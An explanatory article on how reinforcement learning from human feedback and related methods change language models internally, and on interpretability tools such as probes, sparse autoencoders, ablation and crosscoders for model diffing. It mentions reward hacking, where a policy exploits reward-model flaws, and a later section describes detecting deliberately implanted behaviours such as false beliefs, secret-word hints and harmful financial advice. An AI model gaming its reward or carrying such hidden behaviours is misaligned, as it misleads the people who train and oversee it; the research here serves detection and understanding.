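# What reinforcement learning from human feedback changes inside language models, and how far it can be identified

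## How language models are trained on feedback, and how their insides are examined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. People compare replies to the same prompt, and a second neural network learns to predict which reply they prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that replies the second network scores highly become more probable. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in 2022, and Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) name ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the systems that followed in *DPO Meets PPO*. Many developers now add a variant in which a computer program checks the answer instead of a person.

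It is easy to see that a model behaves differently after this training, but much harder to establish what changed inside the network. If a model starts to decline dangerous requests, the training may have created new mechanisms for declining or strengthened existing ones. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, provides methods for telling these apart. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models with up to a few billion parameters, and in many of the experiments a program supplied the reward, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to large commercial systems.

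### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer, which *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023) describes compactly. The model starts with one vector per token, and a stack of layers revises these vectors in turn. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It scores the query against the keys of the current and earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Attention thus moves information from one position to another. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron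 (MLP), applies the same small network to each position separately.

The attention heads and the MLP in each layer add their output to the existing vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A head in an early layer can add information to the stream that an MLP uses many layers later, so most investigations begin with the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

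A language model computes with weights, which are set in training and stay the same for every prompt, and activations, which the weights produce from a particular prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the larger model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are used to process any one token, and 61 layers that work on vectors of 7,168 numbers. Training on feedback changes the weights, but most interpretability tools read or alter activations. To describe what the training did, researchers therefore have to infer a lasting change from its effects on particular prompts.

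### From next-token prediction to policy optimisation

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers call the result a base model, and it does not yet behave like an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that, given a quiz question, continues with another one, because such questions usually come in lists.

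*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, set the pattern for what follows pretraining. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good replies, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT. It has since grown. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how a team at Amazon trained an open base model of 106 billion parameters on 9.01 million examples before any reinforcement learning. They hold that SFT builds broad capabilities and that the later stages mostly refine them. If they are right, much of what an investigator finds in a finished assistant comes from SFT, and comparing the finished model only with the base model would overstate the effect of the feedback.

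Next comes the reward model. OpenAI took a fine-tuned language model, removed its unembedding layer and trained the network to give a prompt and reply a single number. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. To turn pairs into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

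P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Two replies with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88 per cent chance. The training loss for one pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)). The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred reply 2 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower.

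The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the rewards so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The rewards also reflect disagreements among the contractors. They agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, so even a perfect model of their collective preference would often contradict an individual contractor.

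In the last stage, policy optimisation, the language model writes all the replies. It is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. OpenAI had the policy answer 31,000 prompts, scored the answers with the reward model and adjusted the policy's weights to favour high-scoring answers. It also applied a penalty at every token for departing from the SFT model, which served as the reference model. Without a restraint of this kind, a policy tends to exploit flaws in the reward model and produce replies that score well but read badly, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI also mixed pretraining text into this stage because the policy had got worse on public language benchmarks.

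The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers of production systems repeat the three stages, with new preference data, reward models and safety policies each time. As a result, a deployed model seldom allows a single clean before-and-after comparison.

### Reward from people and reward from programs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a correctness check, which gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a typical case. The training software takes 2,847 problems from past programming contests, compiles the C++ program the model writes for each, and runs it against tests. The reward is 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Human preferences are not used to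 calculate the reward, although people wrote the problems and chose the tests.

Some developers use only rewards that a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could unambiguously check the response to every prompt in its training data, and that a learned reward model would only have added noise. But a program can't reliably judge whether a letter is tactful, so developers of general-purpose models tend to combine the two sources of reward, though they arrange the training differently. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the RLVR stages come first and RLHF follows as a separate stage. For the larger of its Nemotron 3.5 models, NVIDIA instead mixed the two in one stage and sent each reply to the checker or reward model that suited its prompt.

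Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is easier to game than a test suite, and they wanted to keep the policy's exposure to it short. During this stage, the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of open-ended prompts graded by another language model, rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. The mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks that the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. Although these results come from a single run and a machine judge, they fit the common view that RLHF mainly changes how a model answers when no answer is simply correct.

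Human judgement now enters this training less directly. Chang and colleagues collected no new judgements and used a publicly available reward model. DeepSeek replaced the separate scoring network with the policy itself, which grades replies against written rubrics. The developers train that grading by reinforcement learning too, and they report using only a minimal set of human annotations. Both DeepSeek and, for its larger model, NVIDIA then add on-policy distillation. They train specialist models separately, let a student model write replies, and move the student's token probabilities towards those of the specialist for the relevant domain. DeepSeek merged more than ten of these specialists, or teachers, in this way. NVIDIA trained one of its teachers, the alignment teacher, primarily with RLHF. In such a system, some of the influence of human preferences reaches the final weights only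 indirectly, through another model's output probabilities.

### The objective and the policy that maximises it

Whether the reward comes from people or from a program, the standard objective has the same form. For each prompt x, training seeks the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a reply drawn from the policy, E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of such replies, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own replies. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. The positive number β sets how strongly divergence is penalised. Zhong and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages reward hacking, and it makes the best policy spread probability over many replies, whereas maximising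 reward alone would make the model always give the top-scoring reply.

The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, write the same distribution with τ in place of 1/β.

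Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. The reference model usually gives a dull one, sometimes a decent one and rarely a very good one.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Decent | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Very good | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

With β = 1, the three reference probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing these by their sum, 1.75, gives the fourth column. The probability of the very good reply quadruples, but it is still the least likely of the three. Halving β squares the multipliers, and the very good reply becomes the most likely. The average reward rises from 0.35 under the reference model to 0.81 with β = 1 and 1.38 with β = 0.5, while the divergence rises from zero to 0.25 and then 1.11.

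Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is meaningless without the scale of the reward. Marks and colleagues set β to 0.5, Chang and colleagues set it to 0.001 in a stage that trained web search, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used 0.1. These values alone don't show which of the three policies drifted furthest.

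A reply that the reference model gives probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times an exponential is still zero. Real models rarely assign exactly zero, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. A reply with a probability of one in a million needs a reward about 13.8β higher to become as likely as one that the reference model gives almost every time, and the training run would first have to sample it. At the optimum, then, policy optimisation redistributes probability among replies that the reference model could already produce.

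The formula does not show whether feedback training adds anything new inside the network. It describes the probabilities of whole replies but not which weights change to produce them, and many different settings of the weights could give the same probabilities. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that favours one reply will shift replies to other prompts. Actual training also stops well before any optimum.

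### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, learns on-policy, from replies that the current policy has just produced. Another network, the value network, estimates how much reward to expect from the text so far, and PPO raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than the estimate and lowers it for those that turned out worse. Zhong and colleagues point out that common open-source versions apply the reward model's score only to the last token of the reply, but the penalty for drift to every token. PPO therefore relies on the value network to assign credit to earlier tokens. PPO also clips, or limits, how much each batch of replies can change the policy, because the replies become a poor guide once the policy has moved far from the version that produced them. With a clip range of 0.2, a batch stops pushing up a favoured token's probability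 once it has risen from 0.10 at sampling to 0.12.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no fresh sampling. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward for a reply as β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore puts the policy's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly, as a classifier of human choices, on a fixed set of better and worse replies. If training has doubled the probability of the better reply and halved that of the worse one, the implied chance that people prefer the better reply is 80 per cent with β = 1, but only 53 per cent with β = 0.1. With a small β, the policy must therefore change a lot before the implied preferences fit the data. Whether DPO reaches the same optimum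 as RLHF is contested. Its derivation suggests that it does, but Su and colleagues argue that DPO targets a different distribution.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) returns to on-policy learning and drops the value network. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this network is typically as large as the policy. Dropping it roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of replies, often 8 or 16, and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The usual version also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. If all replies earn the same reward, every score is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Chang and colleagues point out that, because of the division, a single success in a group of 16 scores +3.75 whether it beat the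 15 failures by a full point or by a tenth of a point of partial credit. When they removed the division in a stage with noisy grading, the policy did better on held-out questions at every matched checkpoint.

The choice of algorithm does not determine the source of reward. Chang and colleagues ran GRPO against a preference model, and Marks and colleagues ran PPO against a score that a program computes from a word list. If a study that used GRPO on mathematics and one that used PPO on conversation disagree about what training did to a network, the algorithm is only one possible cause.

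### Tools for reading and altering activations

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property off another model's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations and gives one of two answers, depending on whether the sum is above or below a threshold. Marks and colleagues used probes to look for traces of feedback. They first trained small open models with PPO to write favourable continuations of film-review openings. The reward added up word scores from the VADER lexicon, for which ten people had rated each word from −4 to +4. They then fed the trained models triples such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", concentrating on the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most. They measured how far the activations on "great" and on "awful" lay from those on "okay", counted the first distance as positive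 and the second as negative, and trained a probe to predict the signed distance. They compared its predictions with the true word scores to measure how accurately the network had learned the feedback.

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about sentiment. Later layers may not use that information, and a base model trained on thousands of film reviews may well contain it before any training on feedback.

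Probes also need someone to decide beforehand what to look for. Reading a network neuron by neuron is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that corresponds to something a person can name. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three at 120 degrees to one another. If each represents a feature, the three features interfere somewhat, but this does little harm as long as they seldom occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles.

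A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x, rewrites it as a list f of feature strengths, and rebuilds the vector from the list:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b), x̂ = W_D f

W_E, W_D and b are weights that training sets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the sum by α, which pushes most of them to zero. If one feature at strength 2 reconstructs a vector as well as four features at strength 1, the penalty is 2α for the single feature and 4α for the four, so training favours the single feature. For "That movie was great", the result might be a handful of active features out of thousands, one of which responds to praise. The autoencoder does not name its features, so a person or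 another model has to inspect the texts that activate each one and propose a name. Marks and colleagues used GPT-4 for this. As with a probe, the result shows that the activations can be described in terms of these features, but not whether the model computes with them.

To answer that question, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. For example, the prompts might be "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of Japan is". A researcher stores the residual stream at the word "Japan" in layer 10, runs the Italian prompt, and replaces the vector at "Italy" in the same layer with the stored one. If the model now answers "Tokyo", the stored vector carried the identity of the country in a form that the later layers use. Repeating the swap at different layers and positions shows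 where the information travels, and swapping the output of one attention head at a time locates it more precisely. Because the conclusion holds only for the pair of prompts tested, it is sensible to try many pairs.

Ablation removes one part of a model's computation and lets the rest run. If an attention head seems to matter for refusing harmful requests, a researcher can set its output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and count the remaining refusals. The average is often the better choice, because later layers may never receive a zero in normal use, and the damage it does may have little to do with refusal. To ablate a single direction, given by a vector v of length one, a researcher replaces each activation h with h − (h · v)v, which deletes everything along v. A drop in refusals shows that the model relied on what was removed. If refusals don't drop, the result is harder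 to interpret, because other heads sometimes compensate for a missing one.

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations instead of removing something from them. A researcher averages the activations on many favourable reviews, subtracts the average on many hostile ones, and calls the difference v. During a new run, the software replaces the activation h at some layer with h + c · v, where c sets the strength. If the model then writes a warmer review, the later layers respond to that direction. This is evidence of a causal effect, but it tells us less than ablation does about how the model normally works, because steering puts the model into a state it might never reach by itself. If c is large enough, almost any direction changes the text, usually by ruining it, so careful researchers also test random vectors of the same length.

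Researchers can apply all of these methods to a single trained model, but the results don't show when in training a feature or head formed. To attribute one to training on feedback, researchers must compare the model with the version from before that training. They either repeat the same test on both models or train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers both at once.

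## What it takes to trace a mechanism to training

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a chat model's residual stream that controls whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and concludes that the model learned to refuse through PPO. That conclusion combines three claims: that the trained model contains this mechanism, that policy optimisation created or altered it, and that PPO, rather than the prompts, the reward or the size of the updates, gave it its present form. The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

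Researchers need a causal test such as ablation, not just a probe, to show that the model contains the mechanism. To show that policy optimisation contributed to it, they must repeat the test on the checkpoint (the stored copy of the weights) from just before that stage. If ablation removes just as many refusals there, the mechanism was already in place. To attribute the mechanism to PPO in particular, they must train the model several times from one checkpoint, with the same prompts, the same reward and a similar amount of drift, and change only the algorithm. Each algorithm needs more than one run, because even two PPO runs end in different weights if their random seeds differ.

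### Interventions that mislead

Even the claim that a mechanism exists is harder to support than it looks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, identified the 12 MLP neurons that mattered most when Qwen3-0.6B, a small open base model, answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. Many researchers would consider this enough evidence to report a capital-city circuit.

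Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, with a typical magnitude of about 2.5 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Later layers evidently rely on this near-constant input, but there is no sign that it has anything to do with Paris. Comparing the selected neurons with random ones could not have revealed this.

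The same control would suit a study of refusal. If a component detects danger, copying its activations from one dangerous request to another should leave the refusal intact, while copying them from a harmless request of the same form should weaken it. Without this check, a researcher comparing the model before and after training could also be misled. If training only shifted a constant that later layers depend on, ablation would do more damage after training than before, and the researcher might mistake this for a new mechanism for recognising danger.

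### Many explanations for one behaviour

A mechanism that passes these controls may still be one of several that would pass. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar, which requires the model to first identify Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, across three base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In 17 of those 28 cases, two sets of neurons with no members in common could each produce this effect alone. Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer had been low, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data.

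Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions together allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic in several ways. One is to compute "A or B" and rule out "A and B". Another is to compute "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either. These two methods always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps, so looking inside the network should show which one it uses.

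Méloux and colleagues could not find a unique explanation of how a small network computes XOR. They tested every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, each with an average of 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network whose states responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's states should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number. Language models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these small networks, but nobody has shown that the problem goes away.

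The number of explanations also depends on how freely the researcher can match an algorithm to a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the match can use an arbitrarily complicated function of the activations. They tried this on a standard task in which the model completes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Language models with random, untrained weights reached 100 per cent on the usual measure, which is how often swapping an internal state changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

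A tool that finds an algorithm in an untrained network will find it both before and after any training stage, so it can't show which stage produced the mechanism. Researchers therefore have to limit the complexity of the functions the tool can use in advance, usually by allowing only linear ones, and apply the same limit to every checkpoint. Sutter and colleagues also observed that the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as pretraining went on, so finding the simplest function that works at each checkpoint may be more informative than testing whether any function works.

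The alternatives may be less different than they seem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the sequence, using five Pythia base models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the tokens were in the pretraining data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated extractions on the same kind of token. Connections found for one group of tokens also helped with the others, and a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and the tests distinguished them. They conclude that the extraction method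 draws from a family of interchangeable circuits.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports the opposite for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. He varied the analyst's choices instead of the inputs, including the type of ablation, the measure of success and the size threshold. Every option came from published software. Of the combinations he ran, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. About 48 per cent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44 per cent mainly in the late ones. The circuits also behaved differently, with agreement of 0.015 on a scale where zero means chance. They were not arbitrary, though. Among circuits of equal size, pairs placed the behaviour mainly in different layers 27 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for random circuits.

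Chat models often learn to reply "I don't know". Suppose an analyst extracts a circuit for that reply before and after policy optimisation and finds that the two barely overlap. On Mahale's figures, two analysts could get the same result from a single, unchanged model. The analyst should therefore keep every setting the same, extract several circuits from each checkpoint to learn how much they ordinarily differ, and run the old circuit in the new model. If the old circuit still produces the reply, the low overlap is not evidence of a new mechanism. The run should keep only the connections that the method selected, because Makou and colleagues found that leaving in a component's other outgoing connections inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

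The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, whereas Mahale changed the measure of success, and circuits chosen by different measures might well do different things. His study also covers one model and one task, and about half of his circuits come from a single measure.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control a model. That position is reasonable for someone who only wants to suppress a behaviour, but harder to accept for someone who says that training created a mechanism, because they have to know whether the mechanism before training and the one after are the same. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that validating an explanation does not identify it, and they want researchers to state the assumptions under which their evidence would single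 out one causal explanation. None of the ten papers they audited had a section that did so.

### Model diffing and the crosscoder

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after a stage of training, much as programmers compare two versions of a file. It is appealing because it doesn't require a complete explanation of either model. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect the changes it makes to be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole network.

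A researcher who already suspects a particular direction can simply test it in both models. For finding changes that nobody has thought of, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. The researcher runs the same text through both models and records the activations at one layer, h_base and h_chat. An encoder reads both vectors and produces a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one per model, and the crosscoder rebuilds both activations from the same list:

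ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

The original loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + α Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

Because the models share the feature strengths, any difference between them has to show up in the decoders. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base decoder has nothing to contribute and should shrink towards zero. Minder and colleagues turn this into a score by dividing the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and rescaling the result:

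Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

They label a feature base-only if Δ is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A feature whose decoders have length 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model scores 0.95. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead measures each model's share of the total decoder length. The chat model's share for the same feature would be 0.91, so cut-offs from one study don't transfer directly to another.

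### How old features came to look new

A base decoder of length zero does not prove that the base model lacks the feature. Minder and colleagues traced two faults to the sparsity penalty, and simple arithmetic shows how both arise.

In what is called complete shrinkage, the crosscoder's penalty makes a feature look entirely new in the chat model even though the base model already had a weaker version. For example, a feature might add a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. The penalty adds α to the loss for every unit of length in the reconstruction. Minimising (true length − rebuilt length)² + α · (rebuilt length) gives a rebuilt length of the true length minus α/2, or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.6, the crosscoder rebuilds a length of 0.7 for the chat model and zero for the base model. The feature therefore scores Δ = 1, and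 the missing 0.3 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

The other fault is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a base-only entry and a chat-only entry. Suppose both models contain the same feature at strength 1, with decoders of length 1. A single shared entry in the dictionary adds α(1 + 1) = 2α to the loss. Two separate entries add α(1 + 0) + α(0 + 1), which is also 2α. The reconstruction is equally good, so the total loss is the same even though only the shared entry describes the feature accurately. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

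They developed a test called Latent Scaling to catch both faults. For a supposedly chat-only feature, it finds the multiplier β that best fits the feature's chat direction to the base model's reconstruction error. It then does the same for the chat model, with the feature's own contribution added back into the error, and divides the first multiplier by the second. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3, the feature's true relative size. A feature that really is specific to the chat model should give a ratio near zero. Running the test on the reconstructions instead of the errors reveals decoupling, because in that case the shared content is in other features.

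Minder and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version, using activations from layer 13. The original crosscoder produced 3,176 features labelled chat-only. Most of them failed at least one of the two tests, which had cut-offs of 0.2 on the errors and 0.5 on the reconstructions. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already reported, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that features exclusive to one model tended to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. In Gemma, the features that failed Latent Scaling most badly were also the hardest to interpret.

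The remedy is to limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their size. A BatchTopK crosscoder ranks features by f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) across a batch of n inputs, keeps the top n · k and sets the rest to zero. No size penalty then pushes a small but useful decoder to zero. The limit also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared feature in two uses up two places where one would do. With an average of 100 active features per input, the same as in the original crosscoder, the chat-only features showed almost no sign of either fault. The 3,176 highest-scoring features from the BatchTopK version also included more genuinely chat-specific features, at every cut-off, than the original's 3,176 chat-only features.

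Many of these features are easy to understand. One fires when a user asserts something false. Its activation reaches about 48 on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and stays at zero when the claim says Paris. Another fires on personal questions to the model, reaching 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Refusal involves more than one feature. One responds to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to a remark about disliking French people, and another does the reverse. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), a shorter account of the work, describes steering the model with such features while it answered a question about making cheese. The model refused, and the reasons it gave depended on the feature.

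The features also have causal effects beyond steering. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Over the first nine tokens of the reply they examined, adding the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ reduced this divergence by 50 per cent, while adding the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, ranking features by Δ did not predict their effect on the divergence. Over whole replies, however, the part of the chat activations that the BatchTopK crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the behavioural difference than the part it captured.

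Dumas and colleagues doubt that crosscoders should be the default tool. A shared feature reduces the error in both models while taking up only one slot, so even a BatchTopK crosscoder is biased towards shared features. They instead trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference h_chat − h_base, which recovered 88 per cent of the behavioural gap, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder. Neither result shows whether chat training created the features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned in training from an existing one that now fires in new situations.

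### Small and narrow changes

The bias towards shared features does the most harm when training has changed only one narrow behaviour. Such a change affects few tokens and contributes little to the reconstruction error, so common shared features take nearly all the available places. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves parts of the dictionary for each model in advance. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, build on that idea. They set aside 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the loss that only the other features, z_Δ, can reduce:

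L_Δ = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (W_tuned − W_base) z_Δ‖²

W_tuned and W_base hold the two sets of decoder vectors. To make the differences easier to see, the researchers have both models generate replies to general prompts, then run every reply through both models.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, that other researchers had deliberately altered. The alterations included false beliefs about baking, a secret word to hint at, a fondness for cats acquired from lists of numbers, and harmful financial advice. Delta-Crosscoder found features that controlled the altered behaviour in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder in four or five, depending on which of the paper's two tallies is correct. To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies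 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out. This check is a sensible minimum, but it is easy to pass. Comparing two models fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different random seeds would better test whether the method flags incidental drift as a meaningful change.

Their steering results suggest that a feature can be specific to the tuned model without being new. When they added the feature behind the harmful advice to the original model's activations, it gave harmful advice too. Its later layers could already turn this direction into behaviour, though the model seldom did so on its own. Fine-tuning may have done little more than activate the direction. They don't describe any of the ten alterations as a result of RLHF, so the tool's success rate in finding them doesn't show what feedback training does.

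### Separating the stages

Comparing Gemma 2's base and chat versions also cannot show which stage of training produced a chat-specific feature, even with a better crosscoder. Google's report on the model describes SFT, then RLHF, then an averaging of models from the different phases, and the feature could come from any of these. There is some reason to suspect SFT in many cases. Minder and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Models ordinarily learn that format by imitating example conversations, before RLHF begins.

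Open model families with a checkpoint for each stage let researchers compare a model before and after each kind of training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes such checkpoints for Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, and for its own OLMo 2. In both families SFT comes first, then DPO on preference pairs, then RLVR. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints shows what DPO changed, and comparing the DPO and final checkpoints shows what RLVR changed. If a refusal feature already has its full causal effect after SFT, neither later stage created it. However, the preferences in Tülu 3 came mostly from another language model, so even a clear result would concern AI feedback and DPO, not PPO against a reward model fitted to human judgements.

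Following a feature across several checkpoints is difficult because a dictionary trained from scratch at each one may divide up the same activations differently. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take a sparse autoencoder trained before fine-tuning and continue to train it, so that each feature can be traced to an earlier one. Another option is to freeze the dictionary and measure how often each feature fires at every checkpoint.

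Comparing checkpoints from consecutive training stages can't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the stages also differ in data and reward. Tülu 3.1 comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its developers kept the earlier stages of the 8-billion-parameter model and replaced PPO with GRPO in the last one. But they also retuned the training settings, so a difference between the two final models could come from either change. DPO is even harder to compare fairly with PPO, because it usually also trains on replies from a different source. Adding a run in which DPO learns from pairs the current model has just written would reduce this problem. If that run produces a mechanism similar to PPO's, then the source of the replies is a more likely explanation than the update formula for any difference between PPO and the original DPO run.

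## Why undesirable behaviour can be suppressed without being removed

A model that stops producing insults after training on feedback may have lost the ability to produce them, or it may still have the ability and seldom use it. Several research groups favour the second explanation. They think feedback training makes only a small change to the pretrained network, which suppresses undesirable behaviour without removing it.

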